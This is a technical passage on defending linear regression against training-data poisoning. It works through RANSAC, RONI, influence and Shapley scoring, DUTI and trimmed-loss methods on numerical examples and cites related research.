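The smallest sample that determines a linear model has one more point than there are features, and every point in it has to be clean. If 20% of the training data is poisoned, each extra feature therefore multiplies the number of draws needed by about 1.25, and ten extra features multiply it by about nine.

Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, tested defences on five datasets with between 6 and 274 features. At 20% poisoning and 99% confidence, the formula gives the following:

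| Dataset | Features | Sample size | Chance of a clean sample | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (computer performance) | 6 | 7 | 21% | 20 |
| Grid (stability of a power grid) | 12 | 13 | 5.5% | 82 |
| Loan (interest rates) | 88 | 89 | 2 × 10^-9 | 2 × 10^9 |
| OMNeT (risk of radio transmitters) | 111 | 112 | 1 × 10^-11 | 3 × 10^11 |
| House (sale prices) | 274 | 275 | 2 × 10^-27 | 2 × 10^27 |

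At a billion draws per second, the search on the House data would take about 65 billion years. This estimate is too low, because a sample of 275 uses up a large part of the dataset. With 840 clean points and 210 poisoned ones, the exact formula gives about 10^32 draws.

Scikit-learn's limit of 100 draws is enough for up to 12 features at this poisoning rate. With more features, the software still returns the best candidate it found, even if every sample contained poisoned points. On the House data, a sample of 275 points would contain 55 poisoned ones on average, and the fitted model would pass exactly through all of them. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that RANSAC reduced the error on the two smallest datasets and increased it on the other three, which is consistent with these numbers.

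The poisoning rate matters as much as the number of features. With 274 features, the search would need about 350,000 draws at a rate of 4% but only 71 at 1%. RANSAC may therefore still be feasible for datasets with many features if the defender has good reason to believe that contamination is very rare.

### Why a different sample size does not solve the problem

A line fitted to a minimal sample of two points is more sensitive to noise than one fitted to all the clean points, especially when the two points are close together. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the slope of a line through two points has a standard deviation of 1.41σ when their features are one unit apart and 0.20σ when they are seven units apart. For a least-squares fit to all eight clean points, the slope's standard deviation is 0.15σ. The slope of the line through (1,1.5) and (2,1.5) is therefore about nine times as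 uncertain as the slope of the full fit.

Larger samples average out some of this noise but are more likely to include a bad point, a trade-off that *ANSAC* (2017) describes. In Case B, only a third of four-point samples are clean, so 99% confidence takes 12 draws instead of five. On the House data, the search is already impossible with samples of 275 points, and larger samples would make it longer.

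Ridge regression allows smaller samples because its penalty gives a unique answer even when there are fewer points than features. Jagielski and colleagues tried five sample sizes, from 25 points up to the full number of clean points, and kept the one with the lowest error. At 20% poisoning, a sample of 25 is clean about once in 265 draws, so it takes about 1,200 draws to get at least one clean sample with 99% confidence. That is feasible, but 25 noisy points provide little information about 274 coefficients, so the fit depends largely on the penalty. Their version also accepts a candidate only if the number of points that don't fit it is smaller than the number of poisoned points, which a real defender would have to guess.

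Another approach keeps the samples small and improves the noisy candidates afterwards. Local optimisation does this by refitting each new best candidate to the points near it, which usually brings in more clean points. *Boosting RANSAC via Dual Principal Component Pursuit* (2021) explains that the right distance threshold depends on the candidate. A line that is slightly off needs a wider threshold to reach the remaining clean points, but this also lets in bad ones. In *Robust Local Optimization Done Right*, Pritts and Köser (2026) found that refinement must use points that the first candidate treats as outliers, but that these points can also pull a good candidate towards a contaminated fit.

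*VSAC* (2021), a faster version of RANSAC for matching images, relies less on local optimisation, which in its tests mainly helped the search stop earlier. The final accuracy depended mostly on the last refit. Both kinds of refinement still need a reasonably clean sample to start from.

### When the bad points agree with one another

RANSAC can work even when most of the data are bad, provided that the bad points are scattered. Scattered points rarely line up, so a few clean points that do can still form the largest group. Fischler and Bolles tabulate the expected number of draws for data in which as few as 20% of the points are clean. At 20%, finding a clean pair takes 25 draws on average. It is reasonable to assume that mistaken landmarks are scattered, but an attacker can put all the poisoned points on the same wrong line.

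Suppose an attacker adds four points to the eight clean ones: (14,8.5), (16,9.5), (18,10.5) and (20,11.5). All four lie on the line y = 1.5 + 0.5x, which also passes within one unit of the first five clean points. With T = 1, this line has nine supporters, while no line close to y = x has more than eight.

RANSAC then refits to the nine points and returns y = 1.30 + 0.52x, with a clean MSE of 2.25. Ordinary least squares on all twelve points has a clean MSE of 1.65. RANSAC does worse because it discarded (6,6.5), (7,7.5) and (8,7.5), the clean points farthest from the false line.

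The attacker needed only a third of the data, not a majority, because the false line passes near some of the clean points. A false line closer to the true one needs even fewer poisoned points. With three poisoned points on y = 0.75 + 0.75x, six clean points would also fit that line, and it would also win by nine to eight, although the resulting error would be smaller.

Searching longer does not help the defender. Only six of the 66 possible pairs give the false line, y = 1.5 + 0.5x, exactly, while 13 give a line that all eight clean points support. A short search might happen to miss the false line, but 49 draws would find it with 99% confidence. Requiring at least seven supporters does not help either, because both lines have more than seven.

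Jagielski and colleagues similarly argue that RANSAC is not robust to their "inlier" attacks, in which an attacker chooses points to mislead the model as much as possible. Their experiments support this.

Data can contain more than one line without any tampering, as when a picture has several straight edges. For such cases, *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm* (Fisher, 2002) advises removing the points that belong to the first line and running the search again. A defender can do the same to check whether the rejected points form a pattern of their own. A second line would be a reason to investigate, but the number of points that fit each line is not enough to show which one is genuine.

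### Scoring residuals instead of counting points

With a threshold of T = 1, counting treats a point at distance 0.99 from a line as full support and a point at 1.01 as none. Later variants score how well each point fits. The simplest, MSAC, adds up the squared residuals, capping each at T², and keeps the candidate with the lowest total. *SupeRANSAC* (2025) describes MSAC as less sensitive to the exact threshold than counting, and uses MAGSAC++, which averages over a range of possible noise levels.

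Shekhovtsov (2025), in *RANSAC Scoring Functions*, analysed these scores as versions of one statistical model, in which clean residuals are Gaussian and bad ones are spread evenly over a range. According to Pritts and colleagues, the scores lead to almost equally good models with a properly tuned threshold, and only plain counting is measurably worse.

They also propose a score that needs no noise threshold. For each candidate fit, the method sorts the points by distance and finds the cut-off that best separates a tight group from an even background. The analyst only has to specify how widely the bad points could be spread, and overestimating that tenfold widens the implied threshold by 24% to 45%. This should help when the noise level is unknown, but the method still assumes that the bad points are evenly spread rather than clustered.

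In a dataset as small as Case B, finer scoring can even do slightly worse. With T = 1, the MSAC score, where lower is better, is 4.86 for the line through (1,1.5) and (8,7.5) and 4.80 for the line through (2,1.5) and (7,7.5), so MSAC selects the second line. That line has only six supporters, and refitting to them gives a clean MSE of 0.46.

Like counting, MSAC fails against the four coordinated points. It selects the false line y = 1.5 + 0.5x, which has a total loss of 5.75, over the line through (2,1.5) and (7,7.5), which now has a loss of 6.80. Scoring by residual favours the attacker in one respect, because poisoned points can lie exactly on their line and add no loss, while clean data always contain some noise.

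## Filtering with reject-on-negative-impact: testing each point's effect on validation error

Reject on negative impact (RONI) filters training points by their effect on a model's predictions, whereas Huber loss and RANSAC use a point's distance from a line. The defender fits the model with and without the point, compares the errors on a separate validation set, and drops the point if including it makes the predictions clearly worse. The defender does not have to guess the poisoning rate, but must assume that each bad point does visible harm on its own, that the data used for the two fits are mostly clean, and that the validation set is trustworthy.

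### Origin in spam filtering

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues introduced reject-on-negative-impact (RONI) in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. In their "dictionary attack", each email contains 98,568 English words. After training on such an email as spam, the filter scores all of those words as more like spam, including those common in legitimate mail. About 100 of these emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless to most people.

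To test a message, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the existing mail. They trained the filter with and without the suspect message and counted how many more validation messages it got wrong. They did this five times and averaged the results. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by an average of at least 6.8, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers would have caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of the ordinary spam.

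The gap between attack messages and ordinary spam is narrower than the perfect score suggests. A filter trained on only 20 messages is easily swayed, so one ordinary spam message could make it misclassify up to a sixth of the legitimate messages, which made up about half of the 50 validation messages. The researchers also knew which messages were attacks when they compared the two groups, and they described the experiment as preliminary.

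RONI failed against the second attack, which aimed to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam that contained the words the email was likely to use. RONI missed this spam because training on it did little harm to the filter's accuracy on the validation messages.

### The procedure for regression

For regression, the change in validation MSE replaces the count of misclassified messages:

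1. Draw a base set and a separate validation set.
2. Fit the model to the base set and compute its MSE on the validation set.
3. Add the candidate point to the base set, refit and compute the validation MSE again.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the change in MSE.
5. Reject the candidate if the average increase is above a threshold.
6. After testing every candidate, fit the final model to the points that remain.

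The threshold has to allow for the harm that genuine points do by chance. A defender can calibrate it by running the same test on a random sample of ordinary points and rejecting only candidates whose impact is unusually high, for example more than three standard deviations above the median. Poisoned points in the calibration sample inflate the standard deviation and make the threshold too lenient.

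Jagielski and colleagues used 50 validation points and five trials for regression, as in the spam study, and tried several base sizes. They found that RONI could leave a model worse off than no defence. They argue that it worked for spam because one email could contain the whole dictionary, but that it does not suit settings where each point has a small impact.

### Leave-one-out influence

A close relative of RONI starts from the full dataset and removes one point at a time. For least squares, this needs no refitting. Let e be the point's residual from the line fitted to all N points, and let h be its leverage:

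h = 1/N + (x − average x)²/Sxx

Removing the point changes the slope by exactly

−(x − average x)/Sxx × e/(1 − h)

This is the influence formula from the first section, with a minus sign because we are removing the point, and with the residual e divided by 1 − h. Dividing by 1 − h gives the point's residual from the line fitted without it. With several features, the coefficients change by −(XᵀX)⁻¹x × e/(1 − h), where X is the table of features with a column of ones for the intercept, x is the point's row written as a column, and h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

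Dividing a point's residual by 1 − h corrects for that point's own pull on the fitted line, but not for the pull of other bad points. If the data contain only one bad point, at (20,0), its leverage is 0.85 and its residual is −2.92. Dividing by 1 − h gives −20, its true distance from the correct line. With two bad points there, as in Case B, each has a leverage of 0.46 and a residual of −1.58, and the division gives only −2.92 because the other bad point still pulls the line down.

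### RONI on the running example

Suppose the defender has eight more clean points for validation, the mirror images of the original eight across the line y = x: (1,0.5), (2,2.5), (3,3.5) and so on. Any line has the same MSE on these points as on the original eight, so the validation error equals the clean MSE. The table shows the results of testing a bad point against the eight original points alone, and against a base that also contains the other bad point.

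| Candidate | Base set | MSE without candidate | MSE with candidate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, (4,14) | clean | 0.25 | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| Case A, (4,14) | includes (5,15) | 1.53 | 4.25 | 2.72 |
| Case B, (20,0) | clean | 0.25 | 6.49 | 6.24 |
| Case B, (20,0) | includes the other (20,0) | 6.49 | 7.51 | 1.02 |
| Case C, (8,7.5) | clean | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.006 |
| Case C, (8,7.5) | includes the other copy | 0.256 | 0.265 | 0.009 |

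In Case A, the two bad points make each other easier to detect, because each lifts the line by a similar amount and the squared error grows faster than the lift. In Case B, they mask each other. The first bad point causes most of the increase in error, and the second adds only a sixth as much. Removing one lowers the error from 7.51 to 6.49, while removing both returns it to 0.25.

Even so, a clean validation set helps in Case B. The influence formula ranked the genuine point (1,1.5) above both bad points because it measures only how far the line moves. The validation error shows whether the move is an improvement. Removing (1,1.5) raises the error to 8.16, and the two bad points are the only ones whose removal lowers it. A defender who removed the most harmful point and then tested the rest again would find both.

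This becomes harder as the attacker adds copies. With four bad points at (20,0), removing one lowers the error only from 8.12 to 7.91. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the pair in Case B but none of the four.

The test fails in Case C even with a clean base. Each copy of (8,7.5) raises the error by 0.006, and any genuine new record at the same feature value and half a unit above or below the correct line would raise it by the same amount. A threshold low enough to reject the copies would also reject such genuine records.

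### Many points that each do little harm

Suppose a poisoned point has an average feature value and lies r units above the correct line. Adding it to n clean points raises the line by r/(n+1) and the MSE by the square of that. Adding p such points raises the line by pr/(n+p). With 800 clean points and r = 2, one poisoned point increases the MSE by 0.000006, while 200 of them together increase it by 0.16. A single point does rapidly less harm as the dataset grows, even though the harm from the whole attack depends only on r and the poisoning rate.

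Small base sets make the effect of a single point easier to see, but they also make the measurements noisier. If the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.5, adding the same poisoned point to a base of 20 clean points increases the validation MSE by about 0.008 on average. But the line fitted to 20 points is already slightly off, and the added point may happen to correct it, so the measured change varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Averaging over five draws reduces this to 0.009, which is still larger than the effect, so reliable detection would take dozens of draws.

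A small base is also more likely to be clean. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random base of 20 points has an 82% chance of being entirely clean, but if 20% is poisoned, the chance falls to about 1%. Least squares needs at least as many points as coefficients, so data with many features requires a larger base, which is more likely to contain poisoned points. RANSAC has the same problem with the house-price data.

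### When the validation set is contaminated

A few bad validation points can reverse the result of the test. In the running example, suppose one bad point at (20,0) gets into the validation set, making nine points. The correct line, y = x, misses it by 20 units, so the line's validation MSE is 44.7. If the defender tests another (20,0) as a candidate for training, the fitted line tilts down towards the bad validation point and the error falls to 6.7, so RONI would accept the poisoned point.

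The same validation set also makes a genuine point look harmful. Adding (7,7.5) to a fit on the other seven clean points moves the line back to y = x, which is the correct line but slightly further from the bad validation point. The validation MSE rises from 41.5 to 44.7, a larger increase than either bad point caused in Case A.

Mean squared error makes the problem worse because the single bad point dominates the average. The median absolute residual gives the right answer here, rising from 0.5 to 1.8 when the defender adds (20,0) to the training data. The median protects much less when the poisoned points lie close to the clean ones.

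Random sampling does not provide a trustworthy validation set. Nelson and colleagues drew theirs from the same pool as the training messages, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that such a set may contain outliers. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a random validation set of 50 points would contain ten poisoned ones on average. RONI therefore works best with a validation set that the defender has checked independently.

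Recent work has found a related weakness in data valuation, which scores training data by how much it improves a model. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that adding noise to the validation set shrank the training points' scores towards zero. Their method scores a training point by how close it is to the validation points, and noise scrambles which training points are closest. If RONI scores shrank in the same way, a threshold calibrated on clean validation data would let more poisoned points through.

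### Targeted poisoning

Testing on a clean validation set can still miss an attack aimed at a few specific predictions. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes such an attack on classifiers, called StingRay. The attacker starts with ordinary examples that resemble the target but have the label the attacker wants, then changes some of their features to match the target's. The attacker discards any new example whose negative impact is too large, which amounts to running a form of RONI in advance.

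The StingRay poisoning attack succeeded in half of attempts against a detector of malicious Android apps, using 77 poisoned examples on average. Suciu and colleagues ran RONI on 97 of the successful attacks, and it corrected none of them. It also corrected none of the attacks on a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. Their version of RONI had no clean validation set, so RONI may perform better with one.

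They also built a version that measures only the effect on the target. This assumes the defender already knows which prediction went wrong and what it should have been. Even with that advantage, it corrected only 15% of the attacks on the malware detector, 20% on a predictor of data breaches and 40% on the exploit predictor. In the last case, it also removed so much useful data that performance fell to 67% of the unpoisoned level. The poisoned examples changed the target's classification only in combination, so testing them one by one missed most of them.

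The defender has a somewhat better chance of detecting a targeted attack on linear regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that such attacks also affect predictions outside the target, because all predictions share the same coefficients. But some coefficients matter only for a few cases. If 1% of patients take a certain drug, an attacker could distort that drug's coefficient and leave most other predictions almost unchanged. A random validation set of 50 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody who takes the drug.

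### Computing cost

Testing 1,000 candidates with five draws each, and a new base set for each test, takes 10,000 fits. This is practical for linear regression. On the house-price data, RONI took Jagielski and colleagues about 16 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for a trimmed-loss fit. The leave-one-out formula is much faster, because one least-squares fit gives the effect of removing each point. Suciu and colleagues did not run RONI on a neural network that classifies images, because they would have had to train more than 50,000 classifiers for each threshold.

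### Testing groups instead of single points

Removing both bad points in Case B restores the correct line, so testing groups of points could overcome masking, but the groups are hard to choose. Ten points make 45 pairs, while 1,000 points make 499,500, and an attacker can use more than two points. Grouping records by source is more practical. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, so a defender could leave out one contributor at a time and refit the model 59 times. This works if a single dishonest contributor supplied all the bad records, but two dishonest contributors can mask each other just as two points can.

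The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with this by averaging a contributor's effect over every possible combination of the others. *Secure-CHG* (2026) gives the standard formula for K contributors, where U(S) is the model's performance when trained on the data of group S:

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(K − |S| − 1)!/K! × [U(S with i) − U(S)]

The sum runs over all groups S that do not include contributor i. In Case B, suppose two contributors supply one bad point each and the eight clean points are always in the training data. Each bad point raises the error by 6.24 if added first and by 1.02 if added second. The Shapley value for each contributor is the average, 3.63, whereas the leave-one-out value is only 1.02.

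The exact calculation requires 2^K groups, or about 6 × 10^17 for the 59 warfarin contributors, so practical methods must approximate it. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) tests one approximation in federated learning, where contributors train on their own data and share only model updates. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random attacker below a random honest contributor. The AUROC was 0.99 at first but fell to 0.94 and 0.92 against two attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked. The experiments covered image recognition and next-word prediction, so they provide little direct evidence about regression.

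*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how a contributor can also inflate their own score by misreporting data while the value of different groups is being calculated. The paper proposes a remedy that assumes the same contributor is not also poisoning the data, and leaves that combination to future work.

### DUTI: correcting the data to agree with trusted points

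RONI uses validation data only to judge one candidate point at a time. *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) introduces DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), which looks for errors across the whole training set at once. DUTI searches for the smallest changes to the training responses that would make the fitted model agree with a few trusted points. An expert then checks the records it proposes to change.

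For regression, DUTI chooses a correction for each training response, fits the model to the corrected data and minimises the sum of:

- the average squared error on the trusted points, weighted by the expert's confidence in them
- the average squared residual of the corrected training points
- γ times the average absolute size of the corrections

A high γ keeps most corrections at exactly zero. DUTI starts with a γ just high enough to rule out any correction, then halves it repeatedly until it has flagged more records than the expert has time to check. It ranks the records it flags earliest as the most suspicious.

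Without the trusted points, and with ordinary least squares as the model, this is the penalised form of Huber regression from the second section, with a threshold of γ/2. The trusted points provide evidence about where the line should be, which Huber loss lacks in Case B. Suppose the defender trusts the single point (8,8). If only the total size of the corrections counts, the best way to make the line pass through this point is to raise the two bad responses by a total of 40. Splitting this equally moves both bad points to (20,20) and restores y = x.

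The choice of trusted point matters. If the defender trusts (1,1) instead, the smallest correction would lower the genuine point (1,1.5) by 18 units and leave the bad points unchanged. The second term in DUTI's objective discourages this correction because it would leave several training points far from the line. Zhang and colleagues warn that a trusted point, even if correct, may not help find the errors if it is in the wrong place.

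Zhang and colleagues tested the regression version of DUTI on 100 points scattered around a sine curve, after changing 24 responses to turn one of the curve's peaks upside down. The three trusted points all lay near one side of the altered peak. DUTI flagged bad points throughout the peak. They compared it with a method based on influence functions, which estimate how a small change to each response would affect the error on the trusted points. That method found only the bad points near the trusted ones and missed the other half. They also show that the influence method is a first-order approximation to a simplified DUTI. The influence method considers each response separately, whereas DUTI adjusts them together.

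DUTI can also flag genuine data if the model is wrong for another reason, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The tested version corrects responses but not features, and handles training sets of a few thousand points.

In Case C, DUTI would need many more trusted points. The poisoned line predicts 7.77 at x = 8, only 0.23 below the correct value, while individual measurements vary by 0.5. The defender would need about 20 trusted measurements at x = 8 for the gap to be twice the standard error of their average.

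## Fitting with a trimmed loss: choosing the points and the model together

A trimmed loss leaves the worst-fitting points out of the fit altogether. The defender decides how many points to keep, and the method searches for the set of points and the model that together give the lowest loss. Unlike RONI, it judges all the points jointly and needs no validation data. But it assumes that bad points lie further from the correct line than clean ones, and it needs an estimate of how many bad points there are.

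### The objective

Suppose the training data contain n clean points and p poisoned ones, N = n + p in all. The trimmed fit chooses a model and a subset of n points to minimise

average squared residual on the subset + penalty

The penalty is the ridge term or something similar, and is zero for ordinary least squares. For any given line, the best subset is the n points closest to it, so the method looks for the line whose n smallest squared residuals have the lowest total.

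Without the penalty, this is least trimmed squares, which Hubert and colleagues trace to a 1984 paper by Peter Rousseeuw. Its breakdown point is roughly the share of points it discards, up to about 50%. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) describes keeping 75% of the data as a typical choice, and this lets the fit withstand up to 25% bad points.

The best subset is hard to find. Case B has only 45 subsets of eight points, but 1,000 points have more than 10^215 subsets of 800. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026) report in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly. Most software therefore uses a shortcut that may miss the best subset.

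### TRIM step by step

TRIM is the shortcut that Jagielski and colleagues proposed as a defence against poisoning:

1. Choose n of the N points at random.
2. Fit the model to them.
3. Compute the residuals of all N points, and keep the n points with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Refit the model to those n points.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss on the kept points stops changing.

The loss never rises from one round to the next. Step 3 keeps the line fixed and chooses the n points with the smallest total squared residual. The penalty stays the same because it depends only on the model. Step 4 keeps those points fixed and refits the model to minimize the loss on them.

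The loop must also end, because there are only finitely many subsets and the algorithm can never return to one it has left. Each subset has one lowest possible loss, and every round except the last reduces the loss. The number of subsets is far too large to be a useful upper limit on the number of rounds, but Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen.

In Case A, TRIM needs only one round. The two bad points have residuals of 8 from the initial least-squares line, y = x + 2, while the clean points have residuals of at most 2.5. TRIM drops the bad points, and refitting gives y = x with a clean MSE of 0.25.

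### Why it differs from deleting outliers once

A defender could also fit a line once, delete the p points with the largest residuals and refit. TRIM instead selects from all the points again in every round, including those it discarded earlier.

Suppose an attacker adds (8,40) and (8,15) to the eight clean points. Least squares gives y = −5.32 + 2.77x, which predicts 16.9 at x = 8. The point (8,40) is far from this line, but it has pulled the line up so much that (8,15) is only 1.9 away, while the genuine point (8,7.5) is 9.4 away. Deleting the two points with the largest residuals therefore removes (8,40) and the genuine point. Refitting gives y = −1.88 + 1.63x, with a clean MSE of 3.18.

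TRIM then repeats its steps. Removing (8,40), which had been masking the second bad point, has lowered the line to 11.1 at x = 8. That puts (8,15) 3.9 away and (8,7.5) only 3.6 away, so the next round drops (8,15) and restores the genuine point, (8,7.5). The fit returns to y = x.

### Why the starting subset matters

Repeating the trimming and refitting does not always help. In Case B, the defender keeps eight of the ten points. The genuine points (7,7.5) and (8,7.5) have the largest residuals in the least-squares fit to all the data, y = 4.84 − 0.163x, so TRIM drops them and refits. The new line, y = 3.85 − 0.161x, reduces the loss on the kept points from 4.36 to 3.41. The two dropped points are now further from the line, at 4.8 and 4.9, while the bad points are 0.6 away. TRIM would drop the same two points again, so the loop stops. The clean MSE is 9.21, worse than 7.51 for undefended least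 squares and 8.40 for Huber loss.

If the loop starts from the eight clean points, it stays at y = x with a loss of 0.25. Both results are stable because neither step of the loop can improve them. The result with the lower loss is better, but we can choose it only if the search finds it.

Starting from random subsets of eight points rarely helps here. Of the 45 possible starts, 44 contain at least one bad point, and all 44 lead to a downward-sloping line. This happens because the responses of (1,1.5) and (8,7.5) differ by 6, as do those of (2,1.5) and (7,7.5), so any downward-sloping line misses at least one point in each pair by at least 3. The bad points are always within 3 units of a line fitted to a subset that contains them, so TRIM always drops clean points. Reaching the correct line with 99% confidence would take 205 random starts.

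A large random starting subset is about as contaminated as the full dataset, and collecting more data does not change this. With 800 clean and 200 poisoned points, a random subset of 800 contains about 160 poisoned points, rarely over 15 more or fewer. TRIM therefore begins close to the undefended fit no matter how often it restarts. The first TRIM experiments did not reveal this weakness, partly because a flaw involving the order of the rows gave the algorithm an easier start.

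### Starting from a few points

The remedy is to start from very small samples, as RANSAC does. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (Zuo, 2022) lists several approximate algorithms, from one by Hawkins in 1994 to FAST-LTS, which Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published in 2006. FAST-LTS is available in the statistical language R. It uses the same alternation as TRIM, and each round is called a concentration step, or C-step. Hubert and colleagues explain that FAST-LTS draws just enough points to determine a model, then builds the first subset from the points closest to that model.

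In Case B, FAST-LTS draws a pair of points, takes the line through them and keeps the eight nearest points. This works for 27 of the 28 clean pairs. Even the flat line through (7,7.5) and (8,7.5) works, because it is 7.5 units from the bad points and at most 6 from any clean point. The exception is the flat line through (1,1.5) and (2,1.5), which passes 1.5 units from the bad points. Every pair that contains a bad point fails.

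A random pair therefore leads to the correct line 60% of the time, versus 2% for a random subset of eight, and six pairs are enough to find it with 99% confidence. RANSAC with T = 1 found all eight clean supporters from only 13 of the clean pairs. Trimming tolerates a poor first line better because the clean points can be any distance from it, as long as the bad points are further away.

To save time, FAST-LTS usually takes two C-steps from each start, then continues only with the ten subsets that have the lowest loss. The Python package in *RobPy* (2024) lets the user set the share of points to keep and the number of starts. Even with good starts, the search can miss the best subset. *A Repeated Measurements Approach to SoH Battery Modelling of Cyclic Aged Data* (2026) uses a nonlinear version of FAST-LTS to exclude outlying measurements permanently before the main analysis, and warns that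 the fit may reach only a local minimum, which no small change can improve.

With many features, FAST-LTS, like RANSAC, has difficulty drawing a clean sample, and adding a penalty again allows smaller samples. *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) combines a trimmed loss with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The lasso can be fitted to just three points, whatever the number of features, and at a poisoning rate of 20%, about half of all random triples are clean. Three points provide little information about hundreds of coefficients, so a model fitted to a clean triple may still rank the other points badly, but the algorithm uses that ranking only to choose the first large subset.

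### Proda: random samples and one trimmed refit

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, proposed a defence called Proda that combines RANSAC's sampling with a trimmed loss:

1. Draw many random groups of γ points, where γ is at least the number of features plus one.
2. Fit a model to each group.
3. For each model, keep the n points closest to it and refit to them.
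4. Choose the refitted model with the lowest MSE on its n points.

This amounts to FAST-LTS with one C-step per start. Proda sets the number of groups with RANSAC's formula, but aims for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. For Case B with pairs, the formula gives 12 draws. Since 60% of pairs lead to the correct line, the chance that all 12 fail is about 1.7 in 100,000.

The amount of computation grows as fast as RANSAC's. Wen and colleagues tested the defence on four datasets with between 15 and 275 features, but used only the first three to eight features of each to limit computation. They found that larger groups gave better fits, and that results became stable as the group size γ approached the square of the number of features. At a poisoning rate of 20%, groups of 50 points take about 807,000 draws. Using all 15 features of the smallest dataset, with groups of 15² = 225 points, would take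 more than 10^22 draws.

The Proda paper presents Proda as faster than TRIM in the worst case, because TRIM could in principle visit every subset. But the paper's estimates of average time are 0.021 seconds for TRIM and 807 seconds for Proda with groups of 50. These times were not measured but calculated by multiplying the number of iterations by an assumed speed. A defender can also stop TRIM after a fixed number of rounds and run it again from a different starting point.

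The accuracy results also need careful reading, because Wen and colleagues report the MSE on the dataset that each defence returns. A trimmed fit keeps the points it fits best, so its MSE can fall below that of the clean data even if the model is no better. On their bike-sharing data, it falls to about 10^-19, compared with 0.015 for the clean data.

### Finding the exact minimum

Exact algorithms avoid local minima by proving that no other subset is much better. Meng and colleagues estimate that earlier ones could handle about 100 points and 10 features. Their new method solves a slightly different problem, in which the defender does not fix the number of discarded points but pays a price μ for each one. The fit minimises

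½ × (sum of squared residuals of the kept points) + ridge penalty + μ × (number of discarded points)

Discarding a point lowers the total loss when half its squared residual exceeds μ, that is, when the residual is larger than √(2μ). Each point therefore contributes at most μ. MSAC uses the same capped loss, with T = √(2μ), to score RANSAC's candidates, whereas this method minimises it over all possible lines.

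The method also resembles the penalised form of Huber regression, but its penalty for each corrected response is fixed instead of growing with the size of the correction. In Case B, restoring y = x means raising both bad responses by 20. The Huber penalty for this is 40T, so tilting the line gives a lower total loss. With the fixed penalty, the total for both corrections is 2μ, the same as for two tiny corrections.

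Without the ridge penalty, any μ between about 0.3 and 15.8 gives exactly y = x in Case B. These values correspond to residual thresholds between about 0.8 and 5.6, whereas RANSAC already chose the wrong line at a threshold of 4.

The algorithm is a form of branch and bound. It picks a point and splits the problem into three cases: the point stays in, lies too far above the line, or lies too far below it. For each case it computes a lower limit on the loss, and it abandons the case if that limit is above the best loss found so far or if no line could satisfy all the choices already made. When it solves each case exactly, the number of cases grows at most like N^(d+1) for N points and d coefficients, whereas with earlier methods the number could, in the worst case, double with every extra point. The fastest version solves each case only approximately and loses this guarantee, but explores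 a similar number of cases in practice.

With 5,000 points and 20 features, Meng and colleagues got within 1% of the lowest possible loss in about 49 seconds on average. With 50 features, it took about 12.5 minutes. No competing method did either within an hour. However, only 10 of the 5,000 points were outliers, and these had random errors in the response and normal features. The researchers also set μ so that the fit discarded exactly the right number of points. The problem could be much harder if 20% of the points were poisoned in a coordinated way.

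Zuo and Zuo (2025), in *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression*, change the trimming rule. They trim points by depth, a measure of how central a residual is among all the residuals. They report that their estimator can be more robust than least trimmed squares, and that a new algorithm computes it at least as fast.

### What the 2018 bound guarantees

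Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the damage an attacker can do, whatever points the attacker chooses, provided that p is smaller than n. It applies to the global minimum, the best model and subset of all. The proof is short:

1. The n clean points are one of the subsets the method could have chosen. The lowest trimmed loss is therefore no higher than the clean loss, the loss of a model fitted to the clean points alone.
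2. The chosen subset contains at most p poisoned points, so at least n − p of its points are clean.
3. Squared residuals are never negative, so the total for those clean points is at most the total for the whole subset, which is at most n times the clean loss.
4. Dividing by n − p shows that the MSE on those clean points is at most n/(n − p) times the clean loss.

At a poisoning rate of 20%, p/n is 0.25 and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33. The paper gives 1.25 because it uses 20% as the value of p/n, which corresponds to a poisoning rate of 16.7%. In Case B, the bound guarantees that the best fit has an MSE of at most 0.33 on at least six of the eight clean points.

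The guarantee does not cover the other p clean points, which at a 20% poisoning rate are a quarter of the clean data. Jagielski and colleagues argue that when p/n is small, the MSE on the covered clean points must be close to the MSE on all the clean points. That would be reasonable if the covered points were a random subset, but they are the clean points that lie near the fitted line.

The four coordinated points that defeated RANSAC show the difference. They all lie on y = 1.5 + 0.5x, and the defender keeps eight of the twelve points, which is the correct number. The lowest possible trimmed loss is 0.13, for the line y = 1.01 + 0.53x, which keeps all four poisoned points and the clean points at x = 1, 2, 3 and 5. The correct line has a higher loss, 0.25.

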